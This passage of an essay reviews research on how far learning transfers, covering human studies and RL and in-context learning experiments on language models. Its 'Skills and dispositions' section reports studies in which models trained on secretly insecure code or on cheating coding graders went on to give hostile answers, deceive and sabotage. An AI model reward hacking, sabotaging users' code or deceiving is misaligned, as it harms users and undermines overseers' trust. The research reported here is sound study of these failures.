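The psychologist Harry Harlow found an extreme case of such transfer in monkeys. In *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), he showed each of eight rhesus monkeys two objects, one of which always had food under it. After a number of trials, he replaced them with two new objects, and he repeated this for 344 problems. At first the monkeys needed many trials to learn which object to choose. On the last problems, they chose correctly on the second trial about 97 percent of the time. They had learned to stick with their first choice if it had food under it and otherwise to switch.

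By the end, savings were close to 100 percent because the monkeys needed only one example to solve each new problem. But this near-complete transfer was within one family of tasks, and it depended on every problem having the same structure. There is no reason to expect a monkey that had mastered choosing between two objects to be any better at opening a latch, for example.

Making mistakes may be a useful way to vary people's practice. In a review of the human research, the blogger niplav (2024) describes a meta-analysis by Keith and Frese (2008) of studies in which 2,183 people learned to use software or to program. Some trainers encouraged people to explore and make errors, while others steered them away from errors. The people encouraged to explore did better by 0.44 standard deviations on average, and by 0.8 on tasks that required them to adapt what they had learned. Exploring helped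 only when people could clearly see that they had made an error. Adapting a procedure to a new task in the same program is still fairly near transfer.

Computer programming is a better candidate for far transfer, since people apply it to many kinds of problems and have to break each one into steps. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019) combined 105 studies in *The cognitive benefits of learning computer programming* and found an average benefit of 0.75 standard deviations for near transfer and 0.47 for far transfer, to skills such as mathematics, reasoning and creative thinking. School achievement and literacy benefited least.

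The true far-transfer effect of programming lessons is probably positive but a good deal smaller than 0.47, which would be remarkable given the results for chess and music. The effects were significantly larger in studies whose control group had no alternative activity, and larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. When Sala and colleagues allowed for the same two problems in studies of working-memory training, the average effect almost vanished. Programming lessons also often involve coordinates, variables and arithmetic, so some of the improvement in mathematics may come from practising mathematics.

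### Schooling

No training programme is as long or as varied as school. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets with over 600,000 people and estimated that a year of education adds between 1 and 5 IQ points. They couldn't just compare people who left school early with people who stayed, because cleverer pupils tend to stay longer. They therefore used studies of three kinds that deal with this problem:

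| How the studies isolate the effect of schooling | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Compare adults with different amounts of education, allowing for their scores on an earlier test | 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a government made pupils stay at school longer | 2.1 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The last kind of study tests children still at school, so the higher figure may include some gains that later fade. The other two kinds found benefits that lasted well into adulthood. The average across all three is about 3.4 points, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. That is clearly more than cognitive training achieves, but a school year has roughly 800 to 1,000 hours of lessons, while most training programmes take a few dozen at most.

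Schooling might raise IQ scores by making people better at thinking in general, or only by teaching them some of what the tests cover. Many IQ tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach directly. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found benefits in all the broad groups of tests, but that would happen under either explanation if schools teach enough different skills.

Two other studies suggest that people gain specific skills rather than general ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) used the scores of about 1,100 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and a range of tests at about 70. If education had raised general ability, more educated people should have done better across the tests, in proportion to how much each test depends on general ability. The results fitted better with education having separate effects on particular tests.

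Carlsson and colleagues (2015) compared young Swedish men who had spent different numbers of days in school before taking military tests, on dates that were close to random. Ten extra days of school raised scores on vocabulary and technical comprehension by about 1 percent of a standard deviation, but didn't raise scores on logic and spatial reasoning, which depend less on taught knowledge. The men were about 18, so younger children might benefit in other ways, for example by learning to concentrate on an abstract question for several minutes.

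Studies of university education are similarly hard to interpret. Students reason better when they graduate than when they arrive, but most studies can't separate the effect of college from that of getting older, according to the 1987 meta-analysis that Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) rates as the best on the subject. Comparisons between fields of study provide better evidence. Lehman and Nisbett's 1990 study of undergraduates, which followed up the research on graduates, found that social science students improved most at statistical reasoning, while students of natural science and the humanities improved most at conditional logic problems. A general improvement in thinking would not produce these differences between fields.

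Schooling probably works mainly by teaching many skills, each of which applies to a modest range of tasks. After twelve years of school, people can do many things they were never explicitly taught, because many new tasks resemble something they did learn. This variety reduces the need for far transfer, but there is much less evidence that it makes far transfer more likely.

### Expertise

Chess masters have studied tens of thousands of positions, but the memory advantage this gives them seems to be limited to realistic positions. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, then asked them to set it up again from memory. The master put about 16 pieces in the right place, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master's advantage disappeared.

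Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces and remembered each group as a unit. Later experiments with more players found that masters have a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups turn up there by chance. But their exceptional memory is for chess positions, much as S.F.'s was for digits and not letters. Hatano and Osawa (1983) found the same in Japanese abacus experts, who calculate by picturing an abacus. The experts could repeat around 15 digits, about twice the normal number, but had ordinary memories for letters and the names of fruit.

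Judgement seems similar to memory in this respect. niplav quotes Tetlock and Gardner, who wrote a well-known book on forecasting, as saying that bridge players may learn to judge accurately how many tricks they will win, but that such judgement transfers poorly, if at all, to other subjects. niplav looked for the underlying research but found little beyond the bridge result.

The psychologists Hatano and Inagaki proposed two forms of expertise in *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986). Routine experts are fast and accurate at familiar problems, but their skill helps little when conditions change. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can change them or invent new ones. On this account, even a cook who has followed a cake recipe a thousand times can't replace the eggs without knowing what they do. Hatano and Inagaki thought that people become adaptive experts when the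 conditions they work under vary, when they can experiment at little risk and when those around them value understanding.

The distinction is sensible, but it risks being circular if the only sign of adaptive expertise is that somebody adapted. A proper test has to identify the adaptive experts beforehand. Barnett and Koslowski (2002) came close to such a test. They gave unfamiliar business problems about restaurants to restaurant managers and to business consultants with no restaurant experience. The consultants did better, and their answers contained more reasoning about causes. Barnett and Koslowski attribute this to the variety of businesses that consultants see. But consulting firms also hire people who are good at unfamiliar business problems, so the consultants may have had this advantage before they gained any experience.

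Inagaki (1990) found something similar in young children, who are too young to have chosen a career. Those who had kept goldfish at home gave better answers about frogs, an animal they hadn't kept. One child reasoned that a baby frog couldn't stay small for ever, because the goldfish had grown. The children applied their understanding to a new case, but goldfish and frogs are both small pond animals. Families that keep goldfish may also talk more about animals, which could explain some of the difference.

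### Learning the next task faster

Nearly all of the experiments so far give people an unfamiliar task and measure how well they do it without help. Bransford and Schwartz objected to this in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), calling it "sequestered problem solving" because researchers keep people away from the books, colleagues and second attempts they would have in ordinary life. They proposed testing "preparation for future learning" instead. Their test, which is close to a measure of savings, would give people a chance to learn the new task and measure who learns it best.

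One of their examples compares fifth-graders with college students who had to plan how to save the bald eagle from extinction. Both groups produced poor plans, which showed no benefit from the students' extra years of education. But when the researchers asked both groups what they would want to find out, the children asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the students asked about ecosystems and the causes of the decline. The students seem better prepared to learn about the problem, though better questions may not lead to faster learning. The students were also about ten years older, so age rather than education could explain the difference.

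Schwartz and Martin (2004) ran a more direct test with ninth-graders in statistics lessons. Some pupils tried to invent their own way of comparing results measured on different scales, such as a high jump and a long jump, and mostly failed. Others learned a method and practised it. In a later test, half of each group was given a worked example that could help with a harder problem later in the test. The inventors did far better than the others among pupils who had the example, but no better among those who didn't. A test without the example would therefore have shown no benefit from trying to invent a method.

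Other evidence supports the argument about measurement, including Singley and Anderson's experiments with text editors. The one physics student who used her formula on algebra problems had to work out laboriously that a tree's first diameter was "like the beginning speed". On the next problem she spoke of "the first amount", a more general version of the idea that she could apply with less effort. Even S.F.'s failure with letters came from a single session, so it can't rule out that he would have learned to memorise letters faster than a beginner.

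But that is only a possibility, and the clear examples of savings are all between closely related tasks, either from one text editor to the next or between two lessons in statistics. Research on chess and music partly tests for far savings, because the programmes often run for months while children continue their normal lessons. If chess made children learn mathematics faster, their mathematics scores should be at least slightly higher by the end. The studies with active control groups found little sign of this, although those on chess are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

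Bransford and Schwartz are therefore right that the usual experiments underestimate transfer, most of all when a new task has some unfamiliar detail that people can pick up quickly. Nobody has yet shown large savings between tasks as different as chess and mathematics. The ratings below treat new examples of a familiar kind of problem separately from far transfer, because the evidence for the two is so different:

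| Condition | Evidence on new examples of a familiar kind of problem | Evidence on far transfer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Strong: algebra and statistics lessons carry over to new word problems | Moderate: statistical rules reach everyday subjects, but people rarely notice distant analogies unprompted | Small experiments, and tests that look like lessons |
| Varied practice | Strong: slower at first, better on new cases | Weak: programming studies have poor controls, and schooling seems to teach many specific skills | Variety is hard to separate from the amount and quality of teaching |
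| Routine expertise | Strong within the field | Strong evidence against it: memory for digits or chess positions stays specific | Few experts in each study |
| Adaptive expertise | Moderate: understanding helps with nearby problems | Weak: a few small comparisons | Able people may become adaptive experts because they already adapt well |

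## How far do gains from training an AI agent on one kind of task carry over?

AI researchers can train identical copies of a model on different tasks and then test every copy on every task, which psychologists can't do with people. Differences between the copies then come from the training or from chance, not from more able learners choosing certain tasks.

Xi and colleagues did this with two sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model, with about 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They trained each copy in one of their five environments: the web shop, the search-engine questions, the crafting game, the household chores or the grid world. The smaller model gained an average of 50.7 points in the environment where it had practised and 3.3 in the other four, a transfer ratio of about 7 percent. The larger one gained 41.5 and 3.4 points, a ratio of about 8 percent. Its ratio is slightly higher mainly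 because it started with better scores and so had less room to improve with practice.

| 7-billion model trained on | Gain there | Average gain in the other four | Best of the four | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | +57.9 | +4.8 | Grid world, +12.2 | Chores, −2.4 |
| Search questions | +14.9 | +5.9 | Web shop, +18.5 | Chores, −9.8 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 | Grid world, +11.0 | Search questions, +1.0 |
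| Household chores | +65.4 | +3.1 | Grid world, +5.9 | Search questions, −1.6 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 | Crafting game, +5.6 | Web shop, −18.3 |

The averages are small, but individual scores changed a lot. Across both model sizes, 28 of the 40 held-out scores went up and 12 went down. The 7-billion model's largest gain was on the shopping task after training on search questions, because it learned to search better. Before training, it tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, which returned many irrelevant products. Afterwards, it searched for the important details instead. Both tasks require searching well, which makes it a shared element in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense.

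Training in the shopping environment raised scores on the search questions by only about 2 points. Xi and colleagues found that the search and household environments were the hardest to transfer to, which they attribute to the feedback. Both environments accept only exactly valid actions and reward only complete success. The household simulator responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent that has the right idea but words the command incorrectly gets no help in correcting it.

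In the worst case, training in the grid world lowered the larger model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 10.3. Of the five environments, only the grid world gives the agent a list of available actions at each step. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list and performed badly without it. That may be part of the explanation, but the same training raised the smaller model's score in the shop from 15.3 to 28.4. It also slightly improved the larger model at crafting and chores, which don't provide a list. Each row of the table comes from a single trained model, so some of the larger changes could be due to chance.

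The gains carried over far better within an environment. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, nearly as high as the 81.9 it reached after training on both. Much of what it learned was probably how the shop works, which is the same for easy and hard purchases. The gain on hard search questions was smaller. Training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1, compared with 27.0 after training on hard ones.

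### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment until it stopped improving and then moved it to a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. In 15 of the pairs, its final score was lower than that of a model trained only in the second environment, and the average across all 20 was about 2 points lower. Most of the differences were small, but a model that had started with chores scored 13 points lower in the grid world. Xi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training in one environment and then the other worked as well as or better than training only in the second.

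This doesn't rule out savings, because the comparison is between final scores and leaves out how many attempts each model needed to reach them.

The model mostly kept its first skill after training in a second environment. Its score in the shop fell by at most 1.4 points, and the largest loss in any pair of environments was about 9 points, in the crafting game. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a random mixture of tasks from all five. So a single small model can hold several skills, which is useful to a lab that plans to train each one separately. This isn't evidence of transfer, because none of the five environments was held out from training.

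The order of training mattered more for environments the model hadn't seen. A model that trained in the grid world and then on search questions scored 40.6 in the crafting game, compared with 25.0 for one that trained in the opposite order. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from an environment with detailed feedback to one with little works like a course that gets harder.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got worse results with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They used the same shop and household simulator, plus a simulated science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. Scores in environments where the model hadn't trained fell in 16 of 18 cases and rose by 1.5 points or less in the other two. From one of their two starting points, the model gained an average of 36 points where it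 trained and lost 4 in other environments, a transfer ratio of about −0.12.

Some of this loss is probably forgetting. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues had prepared the model somewhat in environments where it would otherwise have scored close to zero, and such new skills may be easy to lose. But the prepared model's score on Sokoban, which was not part of the preparation, also fell, from 14.1 to between 9 and 12.

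Training on Sokoban lowered scores in other environments less than training in the household simulator did, even though household chores look much more like real work. Liu and colleagues suggest that the amount of text an agent has to read at each step and the length of its plans matter more than realism. Four environments are too few to establish this, so they tested the effect of the amount of text by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall. Training a model in the shop had lowered its average score in the other three environments from 18.0 to 13.3. With the added details, the average was 17.7, so they prevented nearly all of the drop but didn't produce a gain. Psychologists found a larger benefit from varied practice, though mostly on new examples of the same task.

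Letting the model reason in writing before each action also protected its other skills. Models trained on chores with and without such reasoning both became good at chores, but the one trained without it scored 1.0 in the shop, compared with 30.5 for the other. A model can apparently learn responses that work only in the setting where it trained.

### From maths to code, law and medicine

In those experiments, the knowledge an agent needs and the commands it can give change together. Studies of question answering keep the format more constant, since the model always reads a problem and writes an answer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before RL on 16 benchmarks in maths, code and knowledge-heavy fields such as law, medicine and finance. On average, the models improved by 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and got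 3.2 points worse in others. But eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domains, so the results include a good deal of training that hadn't worked.

The three controlled runs by Hu and colleagues are easier to interpret. They gave copies of a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights 40,000 problems each from a single domain, with the same settings:

| Trained on | Maths | Code | Law, medicine and other knowledge |
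|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Better | Better | Worse |
| Code | Weak, inconsistent transfer | Better | Worse |
| Knowledge questions | Better | No clear change | Worse |

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of reasoning each task requires. Maths and code both proceed by exact steps, so practice at one helps with the other, while a legal question requires interpretation and facts about the world. They suggest that knowledge questions helped with maths because looser reasoning includes the stricter kind. Oddly, though, the model in the bottom row improved at maths but got worse at the kind of question it had practised.

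Answer formats may account for some of the poor results on knowledge questions. One of the 18 models scored 3.3 percent on PubMedQA, a medical test with yes, no or maybe answers, before it was trained on finance, and 1.3 percent afterwards. Guessing would score about 33 percent, so the model must usually have failed to give an answer that the grader recognised, even before the training. The drop is therefore weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge.

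The same problem makes it hard to reconcile these results with those in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025). After Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on maths, its average coding score fell from 67.5 to 60.6. But its score rose from 70 to 82 on one of the two coding tests and fell from 65 to 39 on the other. A model that had become worse at programming should have done worse on both. They also found that changing the template around a question between training and testing severely lowers scores.

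Li and colleagues' most impressive case of transfer has a similar weakness. Maths training raised their model's score on logic-grid puzzles from 0.3 to 21.5, but a version of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions scored 31.5 without any maths or puzzle training from them. The maths-trained model may have learned mainly to present an answer properly.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found the clearest pattern by training models on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Maths, code and science improved after training on almost any domain. Logic puzzles, predicting what a program will output, and questions about tables improved substantially only when the model trained on them. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining includes far more maths, code and science than logic puzzles. Training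 in other domains also helped much less on hard maths and coding tests than on easy ones.

Gains can transfer further when tasks share a tool. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on maths problems, but let it write and run short programs while it worked. Its average rose from 44.7 to 53.2 on three broader tests of science and general reasoning, and from 14 to 51 on four maths tests. This gives a transfer ratio of about 0.23, nearly three times that of Xi and colleagues' agents. The model used the same tool and answer format throughout, and a program that solves an equation works as well in chemistry as in algebra. The broader tests also contain plenty of calculation, so much of this transfer is fairly near. Before RL, giving the model the tool had lowered its score on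 the broader tests to 38.7, which suggests that the model had to learn when and how to use the tool.

### Teaching a skill or drawing one out

In the most surprising of these studies, *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) made a model better at maths by training it on conversation. They trained copies of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each. One copy got competition maths problems and a reward for correct answers. Another got ordinary chat prompts and a reward from a second model, which predicted which responses people would prefer without a correct answer to compare them with.

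| Score after training | Maths (MATH500) | Hard competition maths (AIME) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat prompts | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Tidier answers alone don't explain the improvement in maths. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6 to 20.0 percent after chat training, while formatting errors were only 1.8 percent to begin with. Training on a thousand chat prompts was enough to produce most of the improvement.

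The model had probably learned the mathematics in pretraining but used it unreliably, and almost any sensible training probably made it use that mathematics more reliably. A thousand conversations are unlikely to have taught it that much. Similarly, a hint led Gick and Holyoak's students to use a story they already knew.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines training as eliciting a capability if it only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, and as creating one if it extends what the model can do. A higher score alone doesn't show which has happened.

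The usual test gives the model many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the untrained model does as well as the trained one when both get, for example, 64 attempts, RL has probably only made good attempts more frequent. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that RL brought no improvement on this test when the models got many attempts. Cheng and colleagues found the same for their 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, where the untrained model caught up at 64 attempts. On logic-grid puzzles, however, the trained model solved problems that the untrained one never did. The test is imperfect because a model with many attempts sometimes reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Cheng and colleagues could also shift the results by making the models' output more random.

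Some results are hard to explain except by elicitation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which a Qwen model specialised in maths receives random rewards, which contain no information about the right answer. The model still got better at maths after training on a hundred maths prompts. Random rewards reinforce whatever a model does most often, and this model was often right. OLMo 3, an open model without such a strong leaning towards maths, fell from 86 to about 32 percent on school maths problems after similar training.

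But RL can also do more than elicit abilities the model already has. Clay and colleagues took one AIME problem that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in 4 percent of attempts. Training that rewarded only the correct answer raised this to 10 percent, while training that gave partial credit for each of five steps towards the solution raised it to 92 percent. The model combined fragments of reasoning into complete solutions, some of which differed from the one the researchers had in mind. This kind of partial credit is somewhat like tutoring, because someone has to know the steps in advance. And because the experiment used only one problem, we can't tell whether the model learned anything useful for others.

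Experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggest why there is evidence for both sides. RL enabled a model to solve problems it previously couldn't solve in 128 attempts, but only if pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Pretraining covers standard maths and coding heavily, so tests on them tend to show RL drawing out abilities the model already had.

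In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) likewise argues that the answer depends on the starting model, and distinguishes three cases. For example, if an agent occasionally completes a tax return correctly, RL can make it succeed more often. If it can do each step but never all of them together, it needs training that helps it combine them. If it doesn't know the tax rules, practice with a pass-or-fail grade will give it almost nothing to learn from. Qu studied this scheme using artificial tasks and three small models, so it is more of a proposal than a finding.

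If much of the transfer between domains is elicitation, meaning that training draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, then a little training on one subject can improve several others, but only up to what pretraining supplied. That would explain why maths and code improve with training on almost any subject. It would also mean that agents improve little at work people rarely write about, such as using a company's internal software, until a lab trains them on it directly. The range of a model's pretraining text would then matter as much to a forecaster as its list of training environments.

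All of these models are small by commercial standards, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and most were trained on one kind of task at a time. The leading labs train much larger models in many environments at once. Within the range tested, size made little difference to transfer. Xi and colleagues' two models gained almost equally in held-out environments, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved more in their own domains than outside them. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern of transfer at 7 and 32 billion weights, although on AIME their larger model stayed ahead of its untrained version no matter how many attempts both were given. Larger models have more latent ability for training to bring out, so these ratios could be too low for the strongest models, but results from a few small models can't show by how much.

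### Skills and dispositions

Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour almost everywhere if it changes a general tendency in how the model acts rather than a skill. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to imitate about 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't requested and wasn't told about. The model then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did.

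Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code itself wasn't the cause. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's program, and then behaved like that assistant in other conversations.

A disposition can spread this easily because it requires little knowledge of the new task. An agent has to know how a shop works to buy the right shoes, but it can be careless or deceptive in any task. Pretraining also includes many examples of bad characters, so the narrow training may only have to bring one out. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) supports this explanation. The researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to such characters and controlled the effect, and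 they could largely reverse it with a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

Those experiments mostly used imitation, but RL can have a similar effect. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat the graders in its coding environments, then trained it in those environments. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and sabotage in other situations. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. So even if practice at coding doesn't make an agent any better at the grid world, the agent may still carry over its tendency to follow or break rules.

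## Can training on enough different tasks turn a specialised model into a general learner?

Xi and colleagues' agents practised in at most five environments. For agents to learn new tasks with almost no further training, something would have to change as the number of practice tasks grows much larger. Researchers have produced such a change in experiments with tiny models and very simple tasks. The simplicity lets them generate thousands of tasks and calculate the best possible answer to each.

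### Memorising tasks or learning a method

The best-known experiment is already a few years old. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The model gets an input *x*, also eight numbers, and has to predict

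*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈ + noise

One could think of each task as a city and of *x* as a flat's features, such as size, floor and age. Then *w* is how much each feature adds to the price *y* in that city. The prompt contains up to 16 flats from one city with their prices, and the model predicts each price from the flats before it. In an unfamiliar city, it has to work out *w* from the prompt by in-context learning.

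The researchers drew a fixed collection of tasks at random and trained the model only on these. They varied the size of the collection but kept total training at 128 million prompts. Then they tested the model on newly drawn tasks and compared its predictions with those of two formulas.

The memorising formula stores all *M* practised tasks and averages them, with more weight on those that fit the examples in the prompt:

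estimate of *w* = *p*₁*w*⁽¹⁾ + *p*₂*w*⁽²⁾ + … + *p*_M *w*⁽ᴹ⁾, where *p*ᵢ is proportional to exp(−*E*ᵢ ÷ 2σ²)

*E*ᵢ is the sum of stored task *i*'s squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. No predictor does better on the practised tasks.

Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, ignores the practised tasks and uses only the examples:

estimate of *w* = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ*y*

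X contains the inputs, *y* contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. If *x* is a single number, the formula simplifies to Σ*xy* ÷ (Σ*x*² + σ²). The σ² pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, which keeps noise from affecting it too much. No predictor does better on average on tasks drawn from the whole space.

To see how they differ, suppose each task is defined by a single number, *w*, and the model has practised two tasks, *w* = 1 and *w* = 2. Higher floors cost more in both cities. The prompt has two examples, at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, and the noise happens to be zero.

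| True *w* | Outputs in the prompt | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (practised) | 2 and 4 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| −1 (new) | −1 and −2 | 1.00 | −0.95 |

In the new city, higher floors cost less, perhaps because the buildings have no lifts. The stored task *w* = 1 has squared errors of 4 + 16 = 20, and *w* = 2 has 9 + 36 = 45. Both fit badly, but the exponential gives almost all the weight to *w* = 1 because its error is smaller. The memorising formula therefore predicts 3 at *x* = 3, where the right answer is −3 and ridge regression predicts −2.86. More examples wouldn't help, because an average of 1 and 2 can't be negative. Training still favours memorising because it is more accurate in the practised city.

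When trained on up to about 64 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' model behaved like the memorising formula, doing well on those tasks but badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. The researchers located the threshold by training the model for longer on the same number of tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training pushed it back towards memorising. With 32,768 or more, the extra training brought it closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks practically as well as any predictor can. For a smaller model, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

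Given the same 32,768 tasks, the memorising formula did much worse than the model on new ones, so the model wasn't just filling in gaps between stored tasks. When the researchers increased the length of *w* from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer. The transition begins when the number of tasks exceeds the length of *w*, which would mean after eight tasks rather than 16,000. The simplified model probably has much less room to memorise separate tasks, which would explain the gap. In both cases the number of tasks required grows in proportion to the length of *w*, so this proportional relationship seems more dependable than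 the specific number of tasks.

Measured by how much training it saves on new tasks, this model is the closest anyone has come to building a general learner. Once it has trained on enough tasks, it can learn a new one from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. A forecaster who tested it after 64 tasks would have seen little sign of this ability.

### Number and range

All of those tasks, practised and new, were drawn at random from the same distribution. A lab that builds practice tasks for agents can't sample evenly from all the work in the world, so its tasks will cover some kinds of work, such as online shopping, much more than others, such as tax returns. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when practice covers only one region of the possible tasks.

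They used regression again, with ten numbers in *w*, but fixed its length at 1, so each task was a point on a sphere. The practice tasks all lay within a certain angle of one pole. When the angle was 15°, the tasks were nearly identical. At 90° they covered half the sphere, and at 180° all of it. The hardest test tasks lay near the opposite pole, where every feature that raises the price in a typical practice city lowers it instead.

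Models trained on tasks spanning less than about 120° did well only on tasks from that range. Models trained on a wider range did about equally well on all tasks, including those at the opposite pole. With noisy outputs, the threshold was about 135°.

This is less dramatic than it sounds, because on a ten-dimensional sphere, 120° already covers about 94 percent of the surface and 135° covers over 99 percent. The models were extending their skill to a small remainder, though those tasks were the most unlike the typical practice task. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold stayed near 120° even when *w* had only three numbers and that angle covered just 75 percent of the surface.

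Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models to vary the range and the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048) separately. The resulting phase diagram, a map of which behaviour occurs under which conditions, has three regions:

| Practice tasks | New tasks inside the range | New tasks outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, from a narrow range | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, from a wide range | Succeeds | Succeeds |

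The boundaries depend on each other. If a few training tasks are spread over a wide range, they cover it too thinly, and the model fails even on new tasks within that range.

The range of training tasks matters separately from their number, because a model trained on a narrow range benefits from specialising. If higher floors cost more in every practice city, training can build that pattern into the model, which then needs fewer examples to estimate the rest. Goddard and colleagues found that their narrowly trained models beat ordinary least squares, a standard method with no such pattern built in, when the prompt was short. Adding a thousand more cities of the same kind would only reinforce the pattern, whereas adding cities where higher floors don't cost more makes the model rely on the examples in the prompt.

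There is some evidence of this in real agents. *DIVE* (2026) compared two ways of expanding the training data for agents that use tools. Quadrupling the number of research tasks, from 12,000 to 48,000, while keeping the same search and browsing tools mainly improved the routines the agents had practised. Making the tasks and tools more varied brought larger and more consistent gains on unfamiliar tests.

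Even a wide range has limits if some ingredient is missing from all of it. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved for a simplified transformer that it can learn any new task that combines directions from its training tasks, including combinations it never practised. If one set of cities prices flats by size and another by floor, the model can handle a city that uses both. But it can't learn to use the distance to a park if that had no effect in any practice city. When new tasks lie at an angle θ from everything the training tasks span, the extra error is

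extra error = *q* sin²θ

where *q* is the number of independent directions in the training tasks. At 90° the error is as large as if the model ignored the examples and always guessed zero. A small but complete transformer showed the same pattern.

However, training on tasks that vary in every direction isn't enough. Even Goddard and colleagues' narrowest range of tasks included some variation in all ten directions, but models trained on it still failed elsewhere on the sphere. Goddard and colleagues also cite other experiments in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to the training tasks, as Kwon and colleagues' result would predict.

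In Kwon and colleagues' mathematical analysis, training on two kinds of task that partly overlapped was also faster than training on a single kind covering the same ground. The model got twice as much practice at the overlapping part, learned it first, and then learned the rest quickly. There was no speed-up when the two kinds had nothing in common. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, though here the elements are exact and the researchers know them in advance.

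### Why the general method wins, and for how long

It is odd that the models learn the general method at all, since memorising gives lower error on the tasks they train on. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Ridge regression is the same short procedure however many tasks there are, while a memorised list gets longer with every task. Neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first and move to complicated ones only when these fit the data sufficiently better. Roughly,

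preference for memorising = γ*N*^(1−α) × (advantage in fit) − (extra complexity)

*N* is the amount of training, γ and α are constants, and a third constant adjusts how heavily complexity counts. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by running compression software on each solution's code and data. Once the three constants were fitted, the formula predicted the outputs of their regression models almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.97) and also did well on two other kinds of task.

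Adding tasks makes the list longer and reduces its advantage in fit, since a large enough random sample resembles the whole space of tasks. More training favours the list, because evidence for the better-fitting solution keeps accumulating. With a moderate number of tasks, a model should therefore learn the general method first and lose it as training continues.

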